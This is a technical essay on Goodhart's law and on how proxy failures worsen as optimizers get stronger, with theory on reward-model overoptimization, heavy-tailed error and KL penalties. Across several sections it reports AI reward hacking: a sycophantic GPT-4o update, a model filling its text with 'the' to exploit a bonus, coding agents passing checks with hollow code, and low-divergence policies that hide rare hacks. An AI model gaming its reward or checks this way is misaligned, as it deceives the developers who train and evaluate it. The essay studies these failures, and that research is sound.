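# Which Goodhart Effects Get Worse as Optimizers Get Stronger

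## The four ways a proxy fails and what a stronger optimizer is

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection to what it measures once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the law, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the new wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Writers now apply the law to citation counts, school examinations and artificial intelligence, where developers train systems by rewarding them for high scores.

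Goodhart's law is a loose generalisation that covers several distinct failures. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed four mechanisms in 2017. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops them more fully and argues that how much they matter depends on how much power goes into optimizing the measure, which makes them especially pressing for AI. This doesn't imply that all four get worse as that power grows. Whether each one does depends on what "stronger" and "worse" mean, and people use both words in several ways.

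### The four mechanisms

Suppose a school wants its pupils to learn but can't measure learning directly, so it sets a test and goes by the marks. The mark is the *proxy*, the measurable quantity that the school optimizes in place of its goal. The *true value* is how well an outcome serves the goal, in this case how much the pupil has learned. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, each possible state s of a system has a true value G(s) and a proxy score M(s). The decision-maker, whom they call the regulator, does not know G and has to act on M. In the simplest case, the regulator picks a threshold c and keeps only the states where M(s) ≥ c.

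Regressional Goodhart arises because every mark contains some luck, so selecting for high marks also selects for luck. The model is M = G + noise. The pupil with the top mark probably knows a great deal and probably also had a good day, so her mark overstates her knowledge, even if luck averages to zero across the class. Any inexact measure has this defect, so no choice of test removes it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs in states far from those in which anyone checked the proxy against the goal, and it comes in two kinds. In one, the school's model of how marks relate to knowledge is too simple. Suppose that among pupils with marks between 40 and 70, ten more marks always go with about the same amount of extra knowledge, so the school draws a straight line through these cases and extends it upwards. The true relationship is a curve, because near the top the extra marks come mostly from speed and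 neat working, but the curve is too slight to notice in the middle of the range. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to fitting a low-degree polynomial where the higher-order terms are small, and then selecting for cases where those terms are large.

The other kind is a change of regime. Here the school has the relationship exactly right for ordinary marks, but a different process produces the extreme ones. For example, most papers above 95 might come from pupils who happened to have seen the same questions in an old exercise book. Studying the marks below 95 more carefully would not reveal this. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier version of the taxonomy, gives a toy example in which the proxy is a random whole number from 0 to 1,000 and the true value equals the proxy except at 1,000, where it is 0. The two are almost perfectly correlated, but an optimizer that picks the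 highest proxy score gets a true value of 0.

Causal Goodhart requires the regulator to intervene, whereas regressional and extremal failures require only selection among states that already exist. For example, a teacher who notices that good marks go with learning might drill the class in general test technique or alter the marks. Either would raise marks without improving learning, so the old correlation would no longer hold. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three causal diagrams by where in the chain the regulator intervenes. This failure can occur even if the regulator understood the system correctly beforehand. Someone with a perfect model of wind speeds can still change the wind by building many windmills in one place.

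Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals who knows that the regulator is using the proxy. Pupils who want the certificate more than the education may cheat, an example also used in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023). The agent can cause the failure through any of the other mechanisms, so this category is defined by who causes it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classroom example, a teacher altering the marks is a causal failure if the teacher is the regulator, but an adversarial one if someone else is judging the teacher by those marks.

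### What makes an optimizer stronger

*Optimization power* is how hard someone pushes for high proxy scores. The most direct way to push harder is to raise the threshold, the score needed for selection. A school that admits the top 1% of applicants by mark is optimizing more strongly than one that admits the top half. Most of the mathematical work measures optimization power by this threshold, because doing so requires no assumption about how the optimizer works.

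An optimizer can also get stronger by searching through more candidates. In AI the standard form is *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to the same question and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that a person has to check each answer carefully to judge how helpful or accurate it is, which is too expensive to do millions of times, so developers use the reward model as a proxy for that person's judgment.

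In reinforcement learning, the developer instead optimizes the proxy by adjusting the model itself, step by step, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A model's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its outputs, and more training steps generally move the policy further from where it began. Karwowski and colleagues control the optimization pressure with an adjustable parameter rather than the number of steps. In one version, they give the agent a bonus for acting randomly and then shrink the bonus, which leaves the agent freer to maximize the proxy.

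Researchers often measure how far a policy has moved by its *KL divergence* from the starting policy. For each output, one asks how many times more likely the new policy makes it than the old one did, takes the logarithm, and averages over the outputs that the new policy produces. The result is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a developer samples until an answer lands in the best 1% and keeps that answer, the divergence is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n there is an exact formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use throughout:

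KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.6 nats for best-of-4, 3.2 for best-of-64, and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per question. Best-of-n therefore stays close to the starting policy, while reinforcement learning can move much further because each step builds on the last. KL is a good measure of optimization strength within a single method, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare different methods.

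The last meaning of "stronger" is a more capable agent. Raising a threshold or drawing more samples searches further within a fixed set of options, but a more capable agent has options that a weaker one lacks. For example, six-year-olds will not break into the examination office, however much they want good marks. In 2022, Gao and colleagues judged their own models too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and cautioned that their results might not extrapolate to models that could.

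### Three senses of "gets worse"

The *proxy gap* is the difference between the proxy score and the true value on a common scale. Suppose that knowledge and luck contribute equally to the spread of marks and that both follow a normal distribution. If a pupil scores 20 marks above average, the best estimate is that knowledge accounts for 10 of those marks, so the gap is 10. If a pupil scores 40 above average, the estimate is 20 and the gap is also 20. Taking the marks at face value would overstate the second pupil's knowledge by more, but a school that picks the second pupil should still get the better one.

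A second meaning is that each further step of optimization gains less true value. Some of this decline has nothing to do with Goodhart's law. With a perfect test and normally distributed knowledge, the best of 100 pupils is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, so testing a hundred times as many pupils increases the winner's lead over the mean by only about half. An imperfect proxy can shrink the gains further, even to zero. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves this for a goal uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and an exponentially distributed error. As the proxy score required for selection rises, the expected true value climbs and then levels off. Beyond that point, the proxy carries no information about the goal among the remaining candidates, so greater selectivity neither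 helps nor hurts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law and reserve "strong" for cases in which further optimization does harm.

That harm is *negative scaling*, in which the true value falls as optimization power grows. Under negative scaling, a school that admits only pupils with marks above 95 would end up with pupils who know less than if it had set the cutoff at 90. A widening gap or shrinking gains alone do not count as negative scaling. Karwowski and colleagues measure it as a drop height, which is the highest true reward at any level of optimization pressure minus the true reward at full pressure. They scale the true reward so that the worst possible policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. Across a large set of small simulated environments with randomly drawn goals and proxies, they found a drop in 19.3% of experiments. That figure describes only the environments they simulated,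 but it shows that an imperfect proxy does not have to produce negative scaling.

The formal literature divides the cases slightly differently. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a "benign" case, in which the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the top candidates while the goal keeps rising to its maximum. Its formal definition of the strong case requires the goal to fall all the way to its minimum, so a true value that peaks and then settles halfway down would count only as weak. That is still negative scaling in the sense used here, because the optimizer would have done better to stop earlier.

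The proxy rises in all of these cases, so watching it isn't enough to tell them apart. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update used a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it made the model agree with almost anything. The new version did well on benchmarks, and trial users preferred it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery. OpenAI shipped the update and withdrew it three days later. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. The GPT-4o failure is more like that of a pupil who has become very good at tests without learning the subject. She will also pass new tests of the same kind, so they won't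 reveal the problem.

Whether each mechanism gets worse depends on what "worse" means. Regressional error widens the gap between the proxy and the true value with every increase in pressure, but the true value keeps rising if luck is normally distributed. A teacher who alters marks can widen the gap without limit while learning stays the same. Drilling test technique weakens the link between marks and learning, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the overall result need not be worse than doing nothing. Extremal failure can lower the true value, as with the numbers from 0 to 1,000, but not if the relationship only flattens beyond the observed range.

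Some recent writers define the types of failure by what happens under more optimization. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to coding agents, defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure. It defines extremal Goodhart as the case where, past some threshold, more optimization makes the true outcome worse, and it puts 2,243 recorded runs in which an agent passed the checks with a hollow implementation in this category. This makes negative scaling part of the definition of extremal failure, so whether a stronger optimizer makes it worse is no longer an empirical question. The 2018 definitions are worth keeping because they describe how a proxy fails and leave open what happens as optimization increases.

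### Is the taxonomy right?

The sharpest criticism is that regressional error is not Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, discusses an example from Garrabrant's original list that MIRI's *New paper* repeats. Height helps in basketball, but the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good. The critic replies that a seven-footer is still better on average than someone who is 6'3". Height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse among the tallest people. The critic argues that if "regressional" only means that imperfect measurement gives imperfect results, it is obvious and doesn't involve anything going unexpectedly wrong.

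Much of this depends on what a "good measure" is. The critic concedes that correlations usually shrink within a narrow range, but treats this as beside the point. In the benign case of Majka and El-Mhamdi, the correlation shrinks to zero. A scout choosing among the very tallest candidates would find height almost useless for ranking them, but would still have been right to prefer tall candidates to short ones. Regressional error therefore fits the law if a good measure is one that distinguishes between the candidates left after selection, but not if it is one worth maximizing. On the question of negative scaling, the critic's argument is stronger, at least while the noise is well behaved.

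The other complaint is that the adversarial category is very broad and describes agents, whereas the rest of the taxonomy describes relationships between variables. The critic came to accept the mixed vocabulary but still wanted subdivisions, for instance between rewards whose maximum lies in the wrong place and agents who corrupt the information that reaches the person in charge. Manheim replied below the post that the 2018 paper had already called this part unfinished. Manheim's later paper, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), divides failures among several agents into five types: accidental steering, coordination failures, adversarial misalignment, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option. Accidental steering requires no hostility, because several agents who are each harmless alone can together push a system into a region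 where everyone's proxy fails. Manheim also argued in the reply that every multi-agent failure is fundamentally one of the single-agent failures, brought about by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

If so, one might drop the category. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* does roughly that. It sorts failures by what the decision-maker got wrong: which variables cause which, the shape of the relationship, or the distribution of the noise. Extremal failure becomes an error about shape, and adversarial failure becomes another case where the world changed after the decision-maker studied it. This scheme is tidier, but it discards a difference that matters here. An adversary may well respond to optimization pressure, and may itself be the thing that is growing stronger, while changes that happen for unrelated reasons don't speed up when someone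 optimizes harder.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the four forms "often occur together, but defining them individually is useful", and experiments by Gao and colleagues illustrate both points. When Gao and colleagues optimized harder against a reward model, the true reward rose and then fell. Well-behaved noise cannot produce that fall, so they attributed it mainly to extremal failure. They treated a steady shortfall that was present from the start as regressional, and thought causal failure would look much the same in their data. The division still had a practical use, because they calculated, under some simplifying assumptions, that periodically retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback would reduce the loss behind the fall but would not change the regressional loss.

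## Regressional error: theory of selecting on a noisy measure

Regressional Goodhart requires only a pool of candidates and a noisy score. A candidate's proxy score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the noise. An optimizer picks candidates with high U. The true value of those candidates depends on how often X takes extreme values and on whether X is independent of V.

### Normal noise

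Suppose that V and X are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero. To find the V that goes with a given U, take the quantity V − kU, where k is a fixed number. Its covariance with U is Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero when k = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). Normal variables like these are independent whenever their covariance is zero. With this k, then, learning U gives no information about V − kU, and the average of V − kU stays at zero. It follows that

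E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

On average, the fraction of a lead in the proxy that is real equals the variance of the true value divided by the combined variance of the value and the noise. That fraction is half if the two vary equally, and a tenth if the noise has nine times the variance. Gao and colleagues prove this formula for a normal true reward with normal noise, and show that it holds approximately for any noise that stays within a narrow band. Under the formula, the expected true value always rises with the proxy, at a constant rate.

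In best-of-n, the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. If the true value V and the noise X both have variance 1, the proxy U has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's proxy score averages 2.18, 3.55 and 4.58. Half of that is true value (1.09, 1.77 and 2.29), and the other half is noise, which is the proxy gap. Both roughly double between n = 10 and n = 1,000. For any n, the winner's true value is on average about 71% of what selecting with a perfect proxy would give.

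Multiplying every score by the same k corrects the estimates without changing which candidate wins. When some candidates have noisier scores than others, the noisier scores need a smaller k, so the correction can change the winner. With V still at variance 1, a score of 4 with noise of variance 1 gives an expected true value of 2, while a score of 5 with noise of variance 4 gives only 1.

The correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates weakens slowly as selection gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that, with normally distributed noise, the correlation within the top fraction α goes to zero as α shrinks, but stays clearly positive until α falls to roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the goal. If the noise has a quarter of the goal's standard deviation, that threshold is about one candidate in 3,000.

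The normal model may look too simple to describe a language model, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that something close to it works well. In their version, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and the optimizer learns about these rewards only through M comparisons between pairs of responses. They prove that a policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most

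σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given question. While K is the smaller term, it limits the gain, and a perfect proxy comes close to that limit. Best-of-1,000, at 5.9 nats, gains 3.24 standard deviations out of a possible 3.44. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the optimizer can't do better than to pick the best of those that suit the question. Once K passes this point, a larger budget buys nothing. More data raises the ceiling very slowly: with p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by about 40%. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward, this square-root-of-logarithm law explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

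### Rare large errors

Now suppose the proxy is perfect except for one candidate in 1,000, picked at random, whose score is 100 too high. True value still follows a standard normal distribution. The table gives the winner's expected true value under this proxy, the equal-variance noise above, and a perfect proxy.

| Candidates searched (n) | Perfect proxy | Normal noise | Rare errors of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
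| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.50 |

A pool of ten contains at least one overrated candidate about 1% of the time, so the proxy is almost as good as a perfect one. The chance rises to about 10% in a pool of 100 and about 63% in a pool of 1,000. An overrated candidate beats every accurately scored candidate, whatever its true value. If the pool contains just one, the winner is in effect a random pick, with an average true value of zero. Expected true value peaks at about 2.3, a little above n = 100, then falls to a minimum of about 0.9 near n = 2,500, so noise unrelated to the goal is enough to cause negative scaling.

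The recovery happens because all the errors are the same size. A pool of 10,000 contains about ten overrated candidates, each with 100 points added. Because the added amount is the same, the proxy ranks those ten correctly among themselves, and the winner is the best of about ten. At n = 100,000 the winner is the best of about a hundred, with an expected true value of 2.50, which is above the earlier peak. In the long run, the only harm from the errors is that the search needs 1,000 times as many candidates to reach the same expected true value.

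The size of the error hardly matters either, provided that it exceeds the whole range of honest scores. Errors of 20 would produce the same column of figures. The proxy would then have a correlation of about 0.85 with true value across the whole pool, compared with 0.71 for the proxy with normal noise, yet it would be the one that does harm under heavy search. The correlation mostly reflects ordinary candidates, which a strong optimizer doesn't pick.

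### Heavy tails

If the error has no upper limit, the recovery may not happen. Among the candidates with errors above 100, some will have errors above 200, and some of those will have errors above 400. The largest error then determines which candidate is selected at every level of search, so the choice never comes down to true value among candidates with equal errors.

Whether this happens depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how fast the probability of an error larger than x shrinks as x grows. An error is *heavy-tailed* if that probability eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve. Power laws and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, and normal distributions are light-tailed. Thomas and Kwa's forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) explains the difference by finding the most likely way to reach a high total. If V and X are both standard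 normal, a total of 10 is far likelier to come from 5 and 5 than from 10 and 0, because each extra unit of either reduces the probability by a larger factor than the one before. With heavy tails, later units reduce it by smaller factors, so a high total almost always comes from one extreme component and one ordinary one, and the extreme component is the error if the error has the heavier tail.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into theorems about selecting every candidate with U ≥ t and letting t grow. The negative one has four conditions:

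- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for it.
- The tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Precisely, tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] goes back to E[V], the average of the unselected pool. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The name overstates the result, since the outcome is only as bad as not optimizing at all.

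The proof compares different candidates' chances of passing the threshold. A candidate with true value v passes if its error exceeds t − v. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³. At a threshold of 10, a candidate with v = 3 is 2.9 times as likely to pass as one with v = 0. At a threshold of 1,000, it is only 1.009 times as likely. When every candidate needs an enormous error to pass, a small difference in true value makes almost no difference to its chances, so those that pass look like a random sample. Most of the proof deals with very large values of v, which would still affect a candidate's chances. The condition on V's tail makes such candidates too rare to affect the average.

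The positive theorem also assumes independence. It requires V to have a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) to go to zero as t grows, which is true of normal and bounded errors. Then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit. With a standard normal error and a threshold of 10, a candidate with v = 3 is more than a hundred billion times as likely to pass as one with v = 0. For any level c, the share of passing candidates with V below c goes to zero as t grows, because those above c + 1 are so much more likely to pass. The theorem holds even if the error varies much more than the true value.

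These results hold in the limit, and the true value can rise for a long time before it falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain the fall for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a power-law error. Under a power law, errors that exceed x do so by an average amount proportional to x. Bad candidates need larger errors to pass the threshold, so they overshoot it by more on average, and the highest-scoring survivors are slightly worse than the rest. Raising the threshold then removes good candidates faster than bad ones, until the expected goal returns to its starting value. Exponential errors exceed x by the same average amount whatever x is, so they produce a plateau.

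They also consider the case where both the goal and the error follow power laws. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top candidates tends to 1, so the proxy gets better as selection gets stricter. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, but perhaps only when selection is very strict. In their plotted example, where the error is 1/256 as variable as the goal, the harm appears only at a selectivity of about one in four million, so a search over a few thousand candidates would not reveal it.

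El-Mhamdi and Hoang had no proof for a log-normal error and a bounded goal. In their numerical results, the expected goal rose, fell and then rose again past its first peak, but they doubted the computation was reliable. The curve resembles the recovery from errors of a fixed size, but any second rise must end in another fall, back to the average. This follows from the negative theorem of Kwa and colleagues, which applies because a log-normal error is subexponential and a bounded goal has no tail.

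Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. Wherever the error had finite variance, they set the standard deviation of the true value to twice that of the error, so the proxy and the true value had a correlation of about 0.89 before selection. With normal error, the true value rose across the whole range of n. They also tried three moderately heavy-tailed errors, each with two distributions of true value. In five of these six combinations, the true value peaked around n = 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked at a much larger n. With Lévy-distributed error, which has a tail so heavy that its mean is not finite, the true value never rose noticeably above zero.

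### Why a KL penalty does not help

Developers who train against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, maximizing E[U] − β·KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. They hope this will keep the policy where the reward model is roughly right. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy. No matter how high the target reward or how small the KL budget, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

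Such a policy behaves like the starting policy almost all the time and very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. Suppose again that the starting policy's chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, so a reward above 1,000 is a one-in-a-billion event. Raising this chance to 1% adds more than 10 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence from the starting policy of about 0.15 nats, far less than the 0.6 nats of best-of-4. Aiming for rarer and larger scores requires even less divergence. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also adds more than 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the reward is standard normal, rarer and larger scores require more divergence instead, and the 1% policy would need about 5,000 nats.

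If true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence must have almost the same average true value as the starting policy. The developer would see an excellent reward and a tiny divergence, but no improvement. When V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the penalty works as intended, and the expected true value of the best policy grows without limit as β shrinks to zero.

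The negative result shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed β, reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, and the true value might then grow too. They are more worried about setups that hold KL at a fixed level, because the policy can then raise its reward by making its rare hacks more extreme. To show that this can happen, they trained a one-billion-parameter model with a KL target of 0.5 and added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. By the end, the model was filling its answers with the word, and the proxy reward had passed a billion.

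That failure was easy to see, but the ones in the theorem might be harder to notice because the policy looks normal on nearly every output. A reader of Kwa's forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024) objected that rewards large enough to reshape a policy should show up as outliers in the training records. Kwa accepted the point and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in the text, but remained concerned about future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect. The post also suggests capping how many times more likely the new policy may make any action. Another remedy is to clip the reward to rule out extreme scores. Clipping is a problem where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

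### When error depends on true value

Both theorems about thresholds assume that error and true value are independent, which rules out the worst outcomes. Under this assumption, a better candidate is always at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one. Selection can still lose everything it had gained, but it can't push the expected true value below the average of the pool.

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that true value can fail to keep rising with the selection threshold even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Let V, the true value, be standard normal. For candidates with V between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and for everyone else the proxy is exact. Very high scores then come mostly from middling candidates with large errors, because candidates who reach such scores on merit are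 far rarer. If every candidate's error came from this same normal distribution, average true value would keep rising with the threshold, by a fifth of a point for each point of proxy score. The exact proxy prevents this because the best candidates can no longer benefit from lucky errors, while middling candidates still can.

Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true value in this example as 0, but it is 1. Within the noisy band, a candidate at V = 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold than one at V = 0, and under a normal distribution this makes it far more likely to pass when the threshold is high. The expected true value reaches about 0.74 at a threshold near 1, drops to about 0.3 near 4, and then rises slowly towards 1 without passing it. The counterexample still holds after the correction, because a light-tailed, unbiased error still causes the expected true value to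 fall at first and prevents it from growing beyond 1. If only candidates between −2 and −1 have noisy scores, the same reasoning gives a limit of −1, which is worse than a random choice would achieve.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that harsher selection on a proxy can lower expected true value without limit. In their construction, true value is never positive and has no lower limit. The error has mean zero and the same variance for every candidate, but its tail gets heavier as candidates get worse. Extreme errors are therefore most common among the worst candidates, and harsher selection favours those candidates, driving expected true value towards minus infinity. Checking the proxy's average error and variance at each level of quality would not reveal the problem.

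Dependence doesn't always do damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a goal and an error that are jointly normal and correlated with each other. With a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance, the expected goal among candidates scoring above m is, for large m, approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With c = 0, this is the regression formula again. If the goal has variance 1 and the error has variance 4, a covariance of −0.5 lowers the slope from 0.2 to 0.125. The expected goal still rises without limit if a + c is positive, meaning that the proxy and the goal correlate positively overall. Majka and El-Mhamdi class this case as benign, since the expected goal keeps rising even as the correlation among the top candidates fades to zero.

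Their other main example pairs an exponentially distributed goal with a dependent error that follows a Pareto distribution, a kind of power law. The expected goal then falls to zero, its lowest possible value, which is their strong case. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Heavy-tailed error that is independent of the goal only returns the expected goal to its average, so on their scale the outcome that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic counts as weak.

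Majka and El-Mhamdi write in summary that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when goal and error are both light-tailed. This is too strong as a general rule, because the counterexample with the noisy middle band has light tails throughout. The counterexample works because the error's spread varies with a candidate's true value, whereas in the jointly normal case the true value shifts the error up or down without changing its spread.

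The practical importance of the tail theorems depends on how often real errors are close to independent. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls the independence assumption implausible. People usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they care about in ordinary circumstances, and worry that it will stop doing so in others. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with more mannequins than people. An expert's rating of a research proposal is informative unless the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer doesn't expect such failures to behave like random noise, whether heavy-tailed or not.

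Thomas and Kwa had conceded much of this in their post. They expected ambitious plans to have both more variable consequences and more variable ratings, which breaks independence. They defended the independence assumption as a starting point, arguing that the features that make a plan good, such as solving the problem, may be largely separate from those that merely impress a judge, such as sophisticated vocabulary and an optimistic tone. They also wanted to know whether noise alone could ruin optimization, without assuming that the proxy and the goal conflict. It can, but that doesn't establish that noise is the usual cause. In a comment on his later post, Kwa wrote that he expected real errors to be heavier-tailed than true value and also to depend on it. The result of optimization would then depend mostly on how good or bad the most overrated outcomes are.

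The evidence from reward models favours the critics. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed error, and independent light-tailed error can't explain the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested. But they think it's more likely that the error depends on true reward, because the features that a policy exploits to earn an undeserved score are themselves undesirable.

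## Extremal error: theory of optima far from where the proxy was fitted

Suppose that setting a system to x produces an outcome worth x − 0.05x², and that a developer has only observed settings between 0 and 2. The squared term never exceeds 0.2 in that range, so the developer drops it and uses x as the proxy. If the observations cover the range evenly, the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.9996. An optimizer that maximizes this proxy pushes x as high as it can.

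| Highest x within reach | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | −40 |

The true value peaks at x = 10. An optimizer that can reach 10 does nearly three times as well as one that stays within the observed range, while one that can reach 40 does great damage. All four optimizers use the same proxy, so the difference comes from how far the proxy's optimum lies from the observed range, not from the quality of the fit. Independent noise can at worst lower the expected true value to the pool's average, but here the error grows steadily with x, and the true value falls without limit.

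A better fit gives only limited protection. If the developer can measure true value between x = 0 and x = 2 only to within 0.2, they can't distinguish x − 0.05x² from x, or from x + 0.05x². At x = 40 these formulas give −40, 40 and 120. If measurements ten times more precise showed no curvature, any squared term could be at most a tenth as large, and the earliest possible peak would move from 10 to 100. That is enough protection against an optimizer that can reach 40, but not against one that can reach 400. It also assumes that the curve is quadratic. If a different process takes over at x = 15, the developer can't detect it by measuring between 0 and 2.

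### Features that the proxy leaves out

The example doesn't explain why true value should start to fall. One common reason is that a goal has several parts that compete for the same resources, and the proxy includes only some of those parts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with L attributes. True utility U and a cost function C both rise with each attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute has a minimum level. The proxy rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

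They prove that if optimization settles at a point, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If one were above its floor, the optimizer could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy score, so optimization would not have settled. The result holds however much people value the omitted attribute.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises utility at first, because the best possible state has 5 of everything and a utility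 of 20. But the proxy is highest with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

The loss is small in this case because it stops at zero. With squared costs, negative well-being would use up resources too, so the optimizer has no reason to go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions under which the loss has no limit:

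- For every utility level u, the affordable states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or worse than u.
- The floor of some omitted attribute is low enough.

For any utility level, a sufficiently low floor then guarantees that full optimization ends at or below that level. Compactness usually comes from diminishing returns. It holds if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and each additional unit costs at least some positive minimum.

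Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which the harm depends on how low the neglected variable can go. True utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. If y can't go below 0, the optimizer ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, which is a loss from a start of x = y = 3 but a small gain from x = y = 2. If y can go down to −10, the optimizer lowers it that far to raise x by another 0.07, to 4.32, and true utility falls to about −5.7.

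Neth objects that compactness is the wrong condition. Compactness holds in this example even when the floor is 0 and the optimizer does some good. It also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although rescaling utility to lie between 0 and 1 would not change the ranking of states or, therefore, the optimizer's mistake. Neth instead proposes Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Full optimization must then end in a state worse than today's. This condition assumes much of the conclusion, but people can judge it directly by asking, for example, whether a recommender that left no community well-being at all would be worse than the present one, however much it earned.

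### The edge of what is achievable

True value can also fall when all the relationships are linear and the proxy omits nothing. Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that state and action, then adding the results, gives the expected reward. If each occupancy measure is a point in space, a reward function is therefore a direction, and points further in that direction earn more reward. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never randomize.

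The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how good the proxy is. If θ is less than 90°, an optimizer that starts inside the solid gains true reward while it can move in the proxy's direction. Once it hits a face, it must move along that face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward.

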